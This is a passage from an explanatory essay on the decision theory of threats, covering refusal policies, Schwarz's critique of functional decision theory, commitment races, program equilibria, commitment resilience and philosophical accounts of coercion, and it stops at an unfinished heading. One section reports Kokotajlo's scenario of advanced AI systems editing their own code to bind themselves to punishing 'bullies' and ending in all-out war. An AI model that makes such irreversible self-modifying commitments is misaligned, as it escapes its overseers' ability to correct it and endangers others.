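A real threatener will sometimes misjudge its target. Suppose that it predicts the target's policy correctly with probability *r*, threatens only targets that it expects to give in, and always punishes a refusal. A target whose policy is to give in will face a threat with probability *r* and lose 20, or 20*r* on average. A target whose policy is to refuse will face a threat only if the threatener gets it wrong, and will then lose 100, or 100(1 − *r*) on average. Refusing is the better policy when

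100(1 − *r*) < 20*r*, that is, when *r* > 100/120, or five in six.

If the threatener is right 99 per cent of the time, the target loses 1 on average by refusing and 19.8 by giving in. If the threatener is only guessing, and is right half the time, the target loses 50 on average by refusing and 10 by giving in.

Control over pain makes a policy of refusing cheaper to keep up. With a perfect switch, the target loses 30 instead of 100 when a threatener gets it wrong, and refusing is the better policy when

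30(1 − *r*) < 20*r*, that is, when *r* > 30/50, or three in five.

Less complete control over pain gives results in between.

| Control over pain | Expected loss if the harm follows | Accuracy above which refusing is the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 83% |
| A technique that halves the suffering | 65 | 76% |
| A switch that fails one time in ten | 37 | 65% |
| A perfect switch | 30 | 60% |

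A threatener that knows about the switch can cancel this advantage by demanding less. If it demands something worth 6 instead of 20, refusing is again the better policy only if the threatener is right more than five times in six. But the threatener then gains only 6 from each success and still loses 10 by punishing each refusal, so it has to succeed more than five times in eight to profit, instead of more than one time in three.

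The calculation also assumes that the threatener is equally good at recognising both kinds of target. How well a refuser fares depends mostly on how often threateners mistake it for someone who will give in. If threateners recognise every target that would give in, refusing is the better policy as long as they wrongly threaten fewer than one refuser in five. If they miss half of the targets that would give in, the limit falls to one in ten, because those targets are threatened less often and so lose less by their policy.

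Refusers also protect one another. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 agents would refuse, and that a threatener is right about each agent 90 per cent of the time. It will pick out 45 of the 50 who would give in, but also 95 refusers. If it gains 20 from each agent who gives in and loses 10 on each who refuses, threatening all 140 would gain it 900 and lose it 950, so it does better to threaten nobody. The 50 who would have given in are then as safe as the refusers.

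All of this depends on threateners looking at the target's policy before deciding what to do. A threatener who has already committed to threatening everyone will threaten refusers too.

### Whether to judge the act or the policy

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, and later criticized the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if people found out, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, but not perfectly. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. A functional decision theorist would still refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thought this was insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not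 being blackmailed isn't on the table."

A functional decision theorist would not refuse in every case like this. If the ruin would be as bad as losing $100,000, the calculation above favours refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. This makes Schwarz's case rarer but doesn't answer him, since he is asking about the one person the blackmailer threatened by mistake. Like Parfit's threat-ignorer, who is about to die over a coconut, that person is about to be ruined over a dollar.

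Defenders of the theory reply that we should judge the policy rather than the single act. In their view, the person who faces ruin has had bad luck with a policy that protects nearly everyone who follows it. Schwarz agreed that policies matter to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole lifetime. But he thought a better test of a decision theory was how well its followers do in a wide range of situations, however the situations arose. By that test, people who pay the blackmailer do better. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

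A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave a different reply, which a reader quoted under Schwarz's post. The commenter argued that a person who seems to face blackmail may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, as part of his prediction of what the real person would do. If so, refusing ensures that the real person never receives the demand. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. The argument would be more persuasive if the blackmailer made predictions by running detailed simulations of people who couldn't tell they were simulated. Victims have no reason to doubt that they are real if the blackmailer relies on gossip and guesswork.

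Schwarz also questioned the claim that functional decision theorists do better over a lifetime, since somebody might punish them and reward everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such cases unfair because they penalise agents for how they decide instead of for what they do or what others predict they will do. Schwarz replied that this idea of fairness was tailored to functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist could call it just as unfair for an outcome to depend on a prediction that the agent can no longer affect.

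The theory is also unfinished. To compare giving in with refusing, an agent has to imagine that a fixed procedure gives an output that it does not give, which is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 do not add up to 7,336. Schwarz pointed out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and that nobody has a good account of how to reason from one. Soares and Fallenstein had already admitted that they had no satisfactory way to do it.

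Schwarz preferred to give agents different desires. In his example, Stormy could blackmail Donald over a secret. If Donald is so proud that he would rather expose them both than pay her, refusing is the best choice even for a causal decision theorist, and Stormy will leave him alone.

In the running example, pride would have to make giving in at least 80 worse than before. But a target with that much pride would also refuse when the threatener was only guessing. It would then suffer harm worth 50 on average, compared with the 10 that a functional decision theorist would lose by giving in. Pride is simpler and needs no new theory, but a target that relies on it is worse at telling when refusing is worthwhile.

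### Refusal as a commitment

Another proposal is to treat updateless and functional decision theory as accounts of commitment instead of rational choice. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that an agent should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before a threatener makes a prediction. But an agent can't foresee every situation in which it will wish it had bound itself, so it could make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. It would then behave like a functional decision theorist without having to claim that ruining itself for a dollar is rational or that its decision has any bearing on a past prediction.

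This reading concedes Parfit's main point, that refusing may be irrational when the time comes, but the agent still refuses. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) similarly describes functional decision theory as "costless commitment". The paper discusses a driver who will rescue someone stranded in a desert only if the driver expects to be paid when they reach town. A causal decision theorist knows that she won't want to pay once she is safe, so she would need some way to bind herself, and might have to pay for it. A functional decision theorist pays when she gets to town without needing to be bound, and a driver who can predict this will pick her up. The better the other party is at predicting, the better this works.

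The general commitment has to come early enough. If a threatener bases its prediction on an old copy of a program, a commitment the program makes later helps only if the threatener could have predicted it from the copy. This is less of a problem for people, since hardly anyone has studied another person's earlier self closely enough for it to matter.

People may find it harder to keep such a commitment. Someone who resolves to get up early often manages it, but a resolution to die for a coconut is harder to keep. If threateners doubt that anyone could go through with it, even a sincere commitment will not protect the person who makes it.

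An agent might try to avoid the worst outcomes by building exceptions into its commitment. Parfit's threat-ignorer, for example, could have resolved to ignore every threat except one made when rescuers were about to free him. He would then have handed over the coconut and lived. But Gauthier thought that any such exception might make the disposition less useful. On the island, a threat-fulfiller who knew about the exception would wait until rescuers arrived and then demand far more than a coconut.

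## What happens when the threatener commits first

The claim that nobody would threaten a known refuser assumes that the threatener can still change its plans after learning what the target will do. Parfit saw that this assumption might be false. In his 1984 version of the island story, a man escapes slavery by becoming a threat-ignorer, and Parfit remarks that the slave-owner had foolishly not threatened to ignore any such change. If the slave-owner had bound himself in advance to carry out his threats against everyone, including refusers, becoming a threat-ignorer would have got the man killed.

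### Two stable outcomes

In the running example, suppose each side chooses a policy. The threatener can threaten every target and punish every refusal, or it can threaten only when the threat would work. The target can yield or refuse. Suppose also that a selective threatener never misjudges its target. The table lists the threatener's payoff first.

| | Target yields | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
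| Threatener always threatens | 20, −20 | −10, −100 |
| Threatener threatens only if it would work | 20, −20 | 0, 0 |

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In one equilibrium, the threatener threatens everyone and the target yields. The target would lose 100 instead of 20 by refusing, and the threatener already gets the most it can. In another, the threatener is selective and the target refuses. The threatener would lose 10 by threatening this target, and the target would lose 20 by yielding.

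Both outcomes are stable, because in each one both sides are responding as well as they can to each other. The claim that rational agents never threaten a committed refuser describes only the second outcome. If being rational just means responding as well as possible to the other side, it doesn't determine which side has to adapt to the other.

A perfect pain switch doesn't remove the outcome that favours the threatener, because a target with one should still yield when punishment is certain.

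The payoffs do contain one argument in the target's favour. The threatener gets 20 from a target that yields, whether or not the threatener is selective. From a target that refuses, it gets 0 if it is selective and −10 if it is not. So if the threatener's policy doesn't affect how the target responds, the threatener should be selective, and a target that can count on this should refuse.

This argument is weaker if checking how a target will respond reduces the threatener's payoff. Suppose it reduces the payoff by 1, to 19 from a target that yields and −1 from one that refuses. The threatener then does better to threaten everyone without checking if more than nine in ten targets would yield.

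The argument fails if the target learns the threatener's policy before choosing its own. If the target sees that the threatener will always punish, it yields, and the threatener gets 20. If it sees that the threatener is selective, it refuses, and the threatener gets nothing. So the threatener has a reason to commit to always punishing, the policy that looked worse, as long as the target finds out before it chooses. The target has the same reason to commit to refusing before the threatener chooses.

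### Why both sides hurry

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes what can happen when both sides understand the advantage of committing first. In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before the other does. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve or crash.

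Kokotajlo calls his racers consequentialists, meaning that they look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to any credible threat unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

For Kokotajlo, committing "first" depends on which agent has found out about the other's commitments, not on which committed earlier by the clock. A coward gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it decides, and it can learn about them just by working out what the other agent would do. Careful thought can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, so each side is under pressure to bind itself before it has thought for long.

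Suppose each side believes that if it waits, the other will commit and win, so that the threatener would get 0 by waiting and the target would lose 20. Each also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already committed. If the threatener commits to threatening everyone, it can expect to gain 17 (90 per cent of 20, less 10 per cent of 10). If the target commits to refusing, it can expect to lose 10, half of what it would lose by waiting. So both commit and get the worst payoffs in the table, −10 for the threatener and −100 for the target.

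Neither side has miscalculated. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes the same point about conflict in general. A fight is always worse for both sides than some deal they could have made, but each may still have been right to risk it, given how little it knew about the other.

The target has to be more careful than the threatener, since it has more to lose. On the same assumptions, the threatener should bind itself if it thinks the chance that the target has already done so is below two in three. The target should bind itself only if it thinks the chance that the threatener has already done so is below one in five. A perfect pain switch raises the target's limit to two in three, the same as the threatener's. This puts the target in a stronger position in the race to commit first, but it may also lead to more cases where both sides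 bind themselves, and the target still loses 30 in each of them.

Kokotajlo wrote mainly about advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code. In his example, two such systems think briefly about game theory and each resolves to punish bullies severely. But they use slightly different formulas for a fair share, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. They are already committed to all-out war when they meet many years later.

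Even an intelligent machine may not foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo argues that such agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, so a machine could bind itself before it knew enough to see the danger. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily for everyone, she couldn't make that threat binding. He also once resolved to follow a version of updateless decision theory from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to it.

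Serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be so rare among machines, because few people can take on a lifelong commitment at will, whereas a machine might do it by editing its code. A machine might also have less to fear from retaliation and care less about its reputation. But he was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid disastrous conflicts, partly because aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones, but doesn't think anyone has shown that they always will.

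### Refusing threateners who bound themselves to exploit others

A target can stop being a coward, in Kokotajlo's sense, by considering why the threatener committed itself. If the threatener did so because it expected targets to give in, the target refuses, even though refusing now means losing 100. A threatener that predicted this would have no reason to commit. Functional decision theorists would reason in much the same way.

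DiGiovanni quotes a version of this reply from Udell, who imagined a bot in a commitment race with Yudkowsky. Udell argued that the bot could win only "by accident", by changing itself before it understood why the change would help. A bot that understood its situation would know that Yudkowsky would not reward it for binding itself.

Refusing to yield is the best answer to a threatener that studies its target before committing, but it is less effective against one that commits without knowing whom it will meet. Such a threatener still profits overall if more than one target in three yields, so committing may have been a good bet. When it meets a refuser, it loses 10 and the refuser loses 100. The refusal helps make such bets less attractive, but many other targets would also have to refuse to make them unprofitable.

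The target may also be unable to tell why the threatener is bound to carry out the threat. An angry person may punish a refusal without having chosen that disposition, although anger may have evolved partly because it makes others give in. The target could give in only to threateners who never chose their disposition, but then people would have a reason to send angry or fanatical agents to make threats for them. If it refuses these threateners too, it will suffer every time it meets one.

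The threatener can also adopt the same rule in reverse, resolving to punish anyone who became a refuser in order to influence it. DiGiovanni points out that an agent that wants to avoid exploitation doesn't let its policy depend on the other side's demands, so it can't be confident that the other side's policy will depend on its own. Refusing to be bullied is morally different from bullying, but that difference protects the target only if the threatener cares about it or at least expects to lose by ignoring it.

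DiGiovanni doubts that all sufficiently intelligent agents would come to reason about bargaining in the same way and so make compatible commitments. Agents may face important decisions long before they are that intelligent. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may interpret a situation differently or rely on different evidence. There may also be no single best way to bargain, since what works depends on whom an agent meets. An agent will have learned to be aggressive if most of those it dealt with gave in, and careful if most refused.

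Nobody seems to have developed a general theory of this kind of refusal yet. It is fairly clear what a target should do when one threatener makes one demand, but much less clear when many agents are gradually learning about one another and changing themselves as they learn.

### Choosing a policy before learning about the other side

An updateless agent might seem not to need to race to commit first, because it can work out the best policy later and act as if it had followed it all along.

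DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent some careless mistakes. For instance, an agent that learned of a reasonable formula for a fair share that it hadn't known about could take it into account instead of going to war over it. But this doesn't settle what two updateless agents should do when they meet. Each would weaken its bargaining position by letting its policy depend on the other's demands, so it avoids doing so. They are therefore back in a game of Chicken where both drivers choose at the same moment. Each will be aggressive if its early beliefs make it confident enough that the other will give way, and nothing guarantees that the two agents' beliefs agree.

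Kokotajlo credits Wei Dai, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with describing part of this problem earlier. He compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless too early may bind itself to act on beliefs it formed before it knew very much.

Defenders of updateless decision theory point out that it gives agents no reason to avoid information, since an updateless agent can learn as much as it likes and not act on whatever would let others exploit it. But the agent still has to decide in advance which information it will act on. Suppose the target must choose between always refusing, whatever it learns, and refusing unless it learns that the threatener is already bound. Under the second policy the target never loses 100, but a threatener that knows about the policy will bind itself, and the target will lose 20. The first policy discourages any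 threatener that checks the target's policy before committing, but the target loses 100 whenever it meets one that committed without checking.

In the example, refusing no matter what it learns is the target's better policy if fewer than one in five threateners commit without looking. The target has to estimate that share from its initial beliefs. If it waits to see how a particular threatener has behaved and chooses its policy accordingly, it is already following the second policy. Acting on new information helps an agent avoid disasters but gives others a way to influence it, and no known rule strikes the right balance for every set of initial beliefs.

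An agent may also struggle to convince others that it is updateless. DiGiovanni notes that letting new information change one's decisions works well in most situations, so agents are likely to do it by default. Other agents may therefore doubt that a target will ignore what it has learned once the threatener is about to harm it.

Either side could also refuse to look at what the other has done. A driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold, so the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. A target that can't receive messages can't be swayed by an announcement that the threatener has committed itself. Like any commitment, though, the blindfold works only if the other side sees it in time. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, but each still has to guess whether the other will swerve.

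### Programs that read each other's code

The difficulty so far has been that neither side can be sure what the other will do. Computer programs might avoid this by reading each other's code. Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. They call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

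Such programs can solve the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. DiGiovanni describes a simple program, due to McAfee, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate. A player who submits a different program in order to cheat makes the other program cheat too. Even a trivial difference in the code ends cooperation, but later versions avoid this problem by checking what the other program will do instead of whether its code is identical.

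In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating and need only a way to trust each other. The threatener and the target, however, want different stable outcomes. DiGiovanni calls this a bargaining problem, and reading each other's code doesn't solve it. Suppose the threatener's program checks whether the target's program would yield, and threatens only if it would. The target should then submit a program that refuses without checking anything, because it won't be threatened. But if the target's program yields whenever it finds that the threatener's program would punish a refusal, the threatener should submit a program that threatens and punishes refusal without checking anything, because the target will yield.

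If neither program checks what the other will do, they can end up with the worst outcome. If each tries to run the other to find out, they may never stop, because each needs the other's output before it can produce its own.

The two sides could instead submit programs that toss a coin to choose between the two stable outcomes. On average the threatener would gain 10 and the target would lose 10, and they would never collide. But a target that thinks it can lose nothing, or a threatener that thinks it can get the full 20, has little reason to agree.

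### Who commits first and who commits last

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study agents whose commitments are irrevocable and can depend on what other agents have committed to. They had in mind smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain and usually have public code. They call a game resilient if giving the players this power, in any order, doesn't change the outcomes of rational play.

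The paper's simplest example has the same structure as the running example. One player has a coin and can hand it to the other, who can then set off a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin because the threat of war is empty. If the second player can commit to starting the war automatically unless they receive the coin, the first player hands it over. The game is therefore not resilient. The running example isn't resilient either, because the target loses nothing if nobody can commit but loses 20 if the threatener can commit first.

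A threatener that commits first can punish a target for trying to protect itself, by committing to harm any target that binds itself to refuse. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate is meant to deter an attack. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. An order to retaliate would then cause an attack.

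If the target can't commit first, a friend might be able to help. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example with three unnamed agents, who can be thought of as a threatener, a target and a bystander. The threatener first chooses whether to deal with the target or turn to the bystander. If it deals with the target, the target chooses whether to make a concession. If it turns to the bystander, harm follows, and the bystander chooses whether to soften it. The table shows each agent's ranking of the outcomes, with 1 as the best.

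| Outcome | Threatener | Target | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target concedes nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The target makes the concession | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The bystander softens the harm | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The bystander leaves the harm as it is | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Without commitments, the target would concede nothing, and the bystander would leave the harm as it is. The threatener prefers the first outcome, so it deals with the target.

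Suppose the threatener commits first and the target second. The threatener commits to turning to the bystander unless the target commits to making the concession. The target knows that the bystander wouldn't soften the harm, so refusing would leave the target with its worst outcome. It therefore makes the concession, and the threatener gets its best outcome.

If the bystander can commit before either of them, it can prevent this by committing to soften the harm if the threatener makes that threat. The target would then prefer the softened harm to conceding, so the threat would fail and leave the threatener with its third choice. The threatener does better to make no threat, and the target concedes nothing.

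The same promise is useless if the bystander commits last. By then the threatener and the target have already committed, so the bystander can no longer influence them. If the target has defied the threat, the bystander gains nothing by softening the harm and would rather not do so. The target can foresee this, so it concedes.

Landis and Schwartzbach proved a general version of this result. If a game is not resilient when some number of players can make commitments, letting one more player commit after the others won't make it resilient. A target therefore can't rely on an ally who can act only after the threats and responses are fixed, however sincerely the ally wants to help.

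Changing the game may be more effective. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two smart contracts that hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In the first, both sides pay a deposit, and the buyer loses theirs if they falsely claim that the item never arrived. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. The seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to making a false claim. A buyer who obeys still ends up 20 better off than with no sale, so they obey and lose the deposit. The seller doesn't get any more money this way, so the attack requires a seller willing to hurt the buyer when it costs nothing.

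In the second contract, an outside arbiter settles disputes and sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forces the buyer to make a false claim risks losing the dispute, and the threat to withhold the item becomes weaker. Landis and Schwartzbach showed that this contract is resilient. The seller no longer has a threat worth making, so the buyer doesn't need to be especially brave or committed to be protected.

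But it can be hard to tell whether a game is safe in this way. Landis and Schwartzbach found an efficient way to check two-player games in which both players can see every move, but showed that no efficient method is likely to exist for games in general. An agent in a complicated situation may therefore have to decide whether to bind itself before it can work out whether it is vulnerable.

### A delay before commitments bind

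If the danger comes from agents binding themselves in ignorance, a compulsory delay might help. One proposal relies on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent can withdraw it until then. Each agent submits its final decision in sealed form before its deadline and reveals it afterwards. Only the agent with the later deadline can make its decision depend on the other's.

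Suppose the delay is an hour. At noon the threatener publishes a commitment to threaten everyone and punish every refusal. A minute later the target, which hasn't seen this, publishes a commitment to refuse. The delay gives them almost an hour to notice the clash, which would otherwise end in the worst cell. The target has the later deadline, so it can withdraw if the threatener goes ahead. The threatener does, the target yields, and the payoffs are 20 for the threatener and −20 for the target. If the target had published first, the threatener could have withdrawn instead, and both would have finished at 0.

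The sealed decisions are meant to prevent a second race, in which the threatener hurries to prove before the deadline that it will go ahead. Under the proposal, anyone who learns of a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment, so the threatener would take a risk by showing its decision to the target. A further rule would let the two sides negotiate during the delay and replace hasty commitments with a deal that both prefer.

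The delay makes collisions less likely, but it still rewards whoever publishes first. This may be acceptable when two drivers both want the right of way. It is much worse for the target of a threat, because the system would protect the target from losing 100 by giving it a safe way to hand 20 to a faster threatener.

Agents can also get around the rules. An agent that commits second can refuse to withdraw, to build a reputation for never backing down. Requiring anonymity would prevent this, but would also stop agents from building a reputation for honesty. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it. The target would then have good reason to believe the announcement, but nobody could use the sealed decision to cancel the commitment.

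The delay also doesn't apply to commitments that agents make outside the system. The system's users could agree to penalise these commitments, but each would rather leave that burden to the others. Agents that are already good at making ruthless commitments would have little reason to join, so the system would be most likely to succeed if everyone adopted it before knowing who would gain from it. If some authority could force kidnappers and blackmailers to register their threats and wait an hour, it could probably forbid the threats altogether.

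## Deciding which demands to refuse, and how often

An agent that has resolved to refuse threats has to define them, as would an authority that banned them. If the agent refused every demand that came with an unpleasant consequence, it would stop paying its mortgage and lose its house. If its definition were too narrow, a kidnapper could get around it by describing his demand as an offer to free the hostage for a fee.

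### Threats, offers and baselines

Most philosophical work on coercion since 1969 starts from an essay Robert Nozick published that year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions for coercion. The threatener wants to keep the target from doing something, such as keeping its money. It says it will respond with a consequence that would make keeping the money less attractive than giving it up. The target believes this and gives up the money, partly to make the consequence less likely.

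On Nozick's account, a threat counts as coercion only if the target gives in, so an agent that never gives in is never coerced, though it may still lose 100. Most philosophers who discuss the point agree with him. Others would call a failed attempt coercive too, because the only difference between it and a successful one may be the target's mood that day.

The wording of a demand doesn't always show whether it is a threat, since "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell threats from offers, philosophers compare the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, such as what normally happens. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A salesman who provides a holiday only to people who pay for it also makes keeping one's money less attractive, but he is making an offer, because people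 who keep their money don't normally get free holidays.

Nozick described the baseline for telling threats from offers as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But what people expect to happen can differ from what they think ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

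Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed using those preferences every time. But workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who proposes to fire people for shirking seems to be coercing them. The same problem arises with customers who would like free electricity.

Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before, though he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out what the proposer contributes. By this baseline, the slave owner is making a threat, since there would be no beatings without him, but the merchant is making an offer, since there would be no goods without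 him.

Imagining what would happen without the person making a demand doesn't always show whether the demand is extortion, because some people have a duty to help. A private pharmacist who charges $50 for medicine is making an ordinary sale. A public pharmacist who is supposed to give out the same medicine free, but demands $50 for himself, seems to be extorting money. Each customer pays $50 and would have no medicine without the pharmacist, so the cases differ only in the second customer's right to free medicine.

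Alan Wertheimer based his influential account on rights of this kind. In his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them only if they have no reasonable alternative to giving in. David Zimmerman instead looked at whether the proposer was keeping the recipient from something better. If an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island and stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive.

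According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that different baselines suited different questions. He needed a moral one to decide when coercion is wrong and when it excuses the person who gives in. An agent choosing a policy instead needs to know whether other people would leave it alone if they knew it would refuse. That depends on the threatener's motives. Yet most accounts since Nozick's explain coercion by how the target's situation changes, an approach that *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls "coercee-focused".

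### Would the other party do it anyway?

People who discuss decision theory have looked for a definition of blackmail that doesn't depend on morality, and the essay *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* explains why this is difficult. Blackmail seems to leave the victim worse off than if the blackmailer had done nothing, while trade leaves them better off. But once the demand has arrived, the blackmailer can no longer do nothing, so it is unclear why that option should still matter. Without some such baseline, not blowing up your car would count as a generous gift. The essay suggests that "blackmail" may just be people's name for proposals they already intuitively reject.

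A reader of the essay proposed a test, which is to ask what the other party would do if it did not think you respond to incentives. If it would do the harmful act anyway, it is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, and refusing won't stop it. If it would do the act only to influence you, it is making a threat, and a known policy of refusing gives it a reason not to make the threat.

This works well for an ordinary blackmailer. Publishing the secret would earn her nothing and might get her arrested, so she wouldn't publish it if her victim couldn't pay. But if a newspaper would buy the story, she would publish it anyway, and the victim is bidding against the newspaper.

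A lender usually passes the test too, because it repossesses a house to recover its money and would do so even if the borrower never opened its letters. But suppose evicting the borrower and selling the house would cost $30,000, and the house would fetch only $20,000. The lender might still go ahead so that its other borrowers keep paying. Whether this counts as a threat depends on whether the test covers influence on anyone or only on this borrower.

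Neither reading works well for courts. Judges imprison some people because they are dangerous or seem to deserve it, and would do so even if prison deterred nobody, but much punishment is meant to deter. If the test is about influencing anyone, a parking fine is a threat, and an agent committed to refusing threats should ignore the fine when deciding where to park. If the test is only about influencing this particular offender, a court that punishes someone to deter other people is merely giving a warning. By the same reasoning, a kidnapper who kills a hostage to make the next family pay is also merely giving a warning.

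An agent can't tell from the payoffs which demands to refuse. Suppose a thief can steal something worth 20 to him and 20 to its owner. Compared with a world with no law against theft, where he would steal it, obeying the law leaves him 20 worse off and the owner 20 better off. If he steals and goes to prison, he is 100 worse off and the public is 10 worse off. These are the payoffs in the running example, with the court as the threatener.

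Some defenders of refusal accept the strange conclusion that very intelligent agents would ignore any punishment whose only purpose was to deter them. In their view, a society of such agents could still lock up dangerous members or refuse to trade with them, and the agents would overthrow a government that made unfair threats rather than give in.

A critic replied that a state has good reason to punish each offender as an example to others, so a clever thief who ignores the law will still go to prison. The critic added that if nearly everyone benefits from preventing crime, intelligent people should be able to make deterrence work at least as well as it does now. The reply is persuasive about existing states, because even if one citizen resolves to ignore the law, the courts still have reason to enforce it to deter everyone else.

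A moral baseline does separate the court from the kidnapper, since the hostage's family has a right to its money and the thief has no right to the goods. But if a just sentence leaves the thief no worse off than he ought to be, on Wertheimer's account the court isn't threatening him, and so isn't coercing him. This is a problem because law enforcement has been a standard example of coercion for centuries. Aquinas thought coercive power was part of what made something a law. Kant thought coercion was justified when it prevented someone from interfering with another person's freedom, which implies that justified coercion is still coercion.

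Another reader of the blackmail essay offered a more practical distinction, that people want blackmailers to choose someone else but want traders to choose them. Giving in to a blackmailer encourages her to dig up more secrets, while buying from a trader encourages him to stock more goods. This explains why an agent that sensibly refuses blackmail still pays its mortgage. If borrowers ignored the threat of repossession, nobody would lend to them, much as Hobbes argued that nobody would perform their side of a contract first without some power to make the other party do the same. The distinction also explains why most people accept courts. A thief would be glad to escape punishment, but he probably wouldn't want to live where everyone else could steal from him unpunished.

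A harder case is someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. Most people would call this extortion, but the test treats him like the lender because he would like to blow up the car anyway. Worse, if targets gave in to people like him, others would have a reason to acquire the same tastes. The test can also be harder on a kinder person. When a passer-by wants $1,000 to save a drowning child, the test counts this as a threat if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, but as an offer if he would have walked past.

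### Refusing some of the time

An agent can give in to threats some of the time, as long as it refuses often enough that threatening it isn't worthwhile.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who thinks $5 each is fair could reject every lower offer. That would discourage unfair offers, but the player would get nothing whenever someone made one.

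Yudkowsky suggested accepting unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the other player accepts slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than making a fair offer. If the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9, the other player accepts slightly less than five times in nine, and so still gets the $1 more than half the time.

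The same reasoning applies to threats. Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target yields, *c* what it loses if the target refuses and it carries out the threat, and *f* what it would get from fair dealing. If the target yields with probability *p*, the threatener gets *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is worse than fair dealing when

*p* < (*f* + *c*)/(*g* + *c*).

In one game of Chicken, a driver gets 5 (*g*) if the other driver swerves, and each loses 100 (*c*) in a crash. Tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves would be worth 2 (*f*) to each of them on average. If one driver commits to going straight instead, the limit on how often the other can swerve is 102/105, or about 97 per cent. Swerving 97 per cent of the time leaves the aggressive driver with 1.85 on average, less than the coin toss would give. Never swerving would also discourage aggression, but it would mean a crash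 every time someone was aggressive anyway.

In the running example, *g* is 20 and *c* is 10. The threatener has no right to anything, so *f* is 0. The limit is therefore 10/30, or one in three, which is also the rate of yielding at which threatening becomes worthwhile. A target that yields slightly less often than that loses about 73 on average when it meets a threatener who always punishes refusals. That is better than the 100 it would lose by always refusing, but much worse than the 20 it would lose by yielding.

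Chance helps the driver much more because a crash would be so bad for the aggressor that even a small risk of one discourages aggression. The threatener in the running example loses only 10 by carrying out the threat, so the target has to refuse most of the time. The limit also depends on how much the threatener demands.

| Value of the demand to each side | Yield less often than | Target's average loss near that limit |
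|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 18 |
| 20 | 33% | 73 |
| 90 | 10% | 99 |

Refusing large demands at random is hardly different from always refusing them. Control over pain makes more difference. A target with a perfect switch for pain would lose about 27 on average, instead of 73, when facing the demand for 20.

### What the rule assumes

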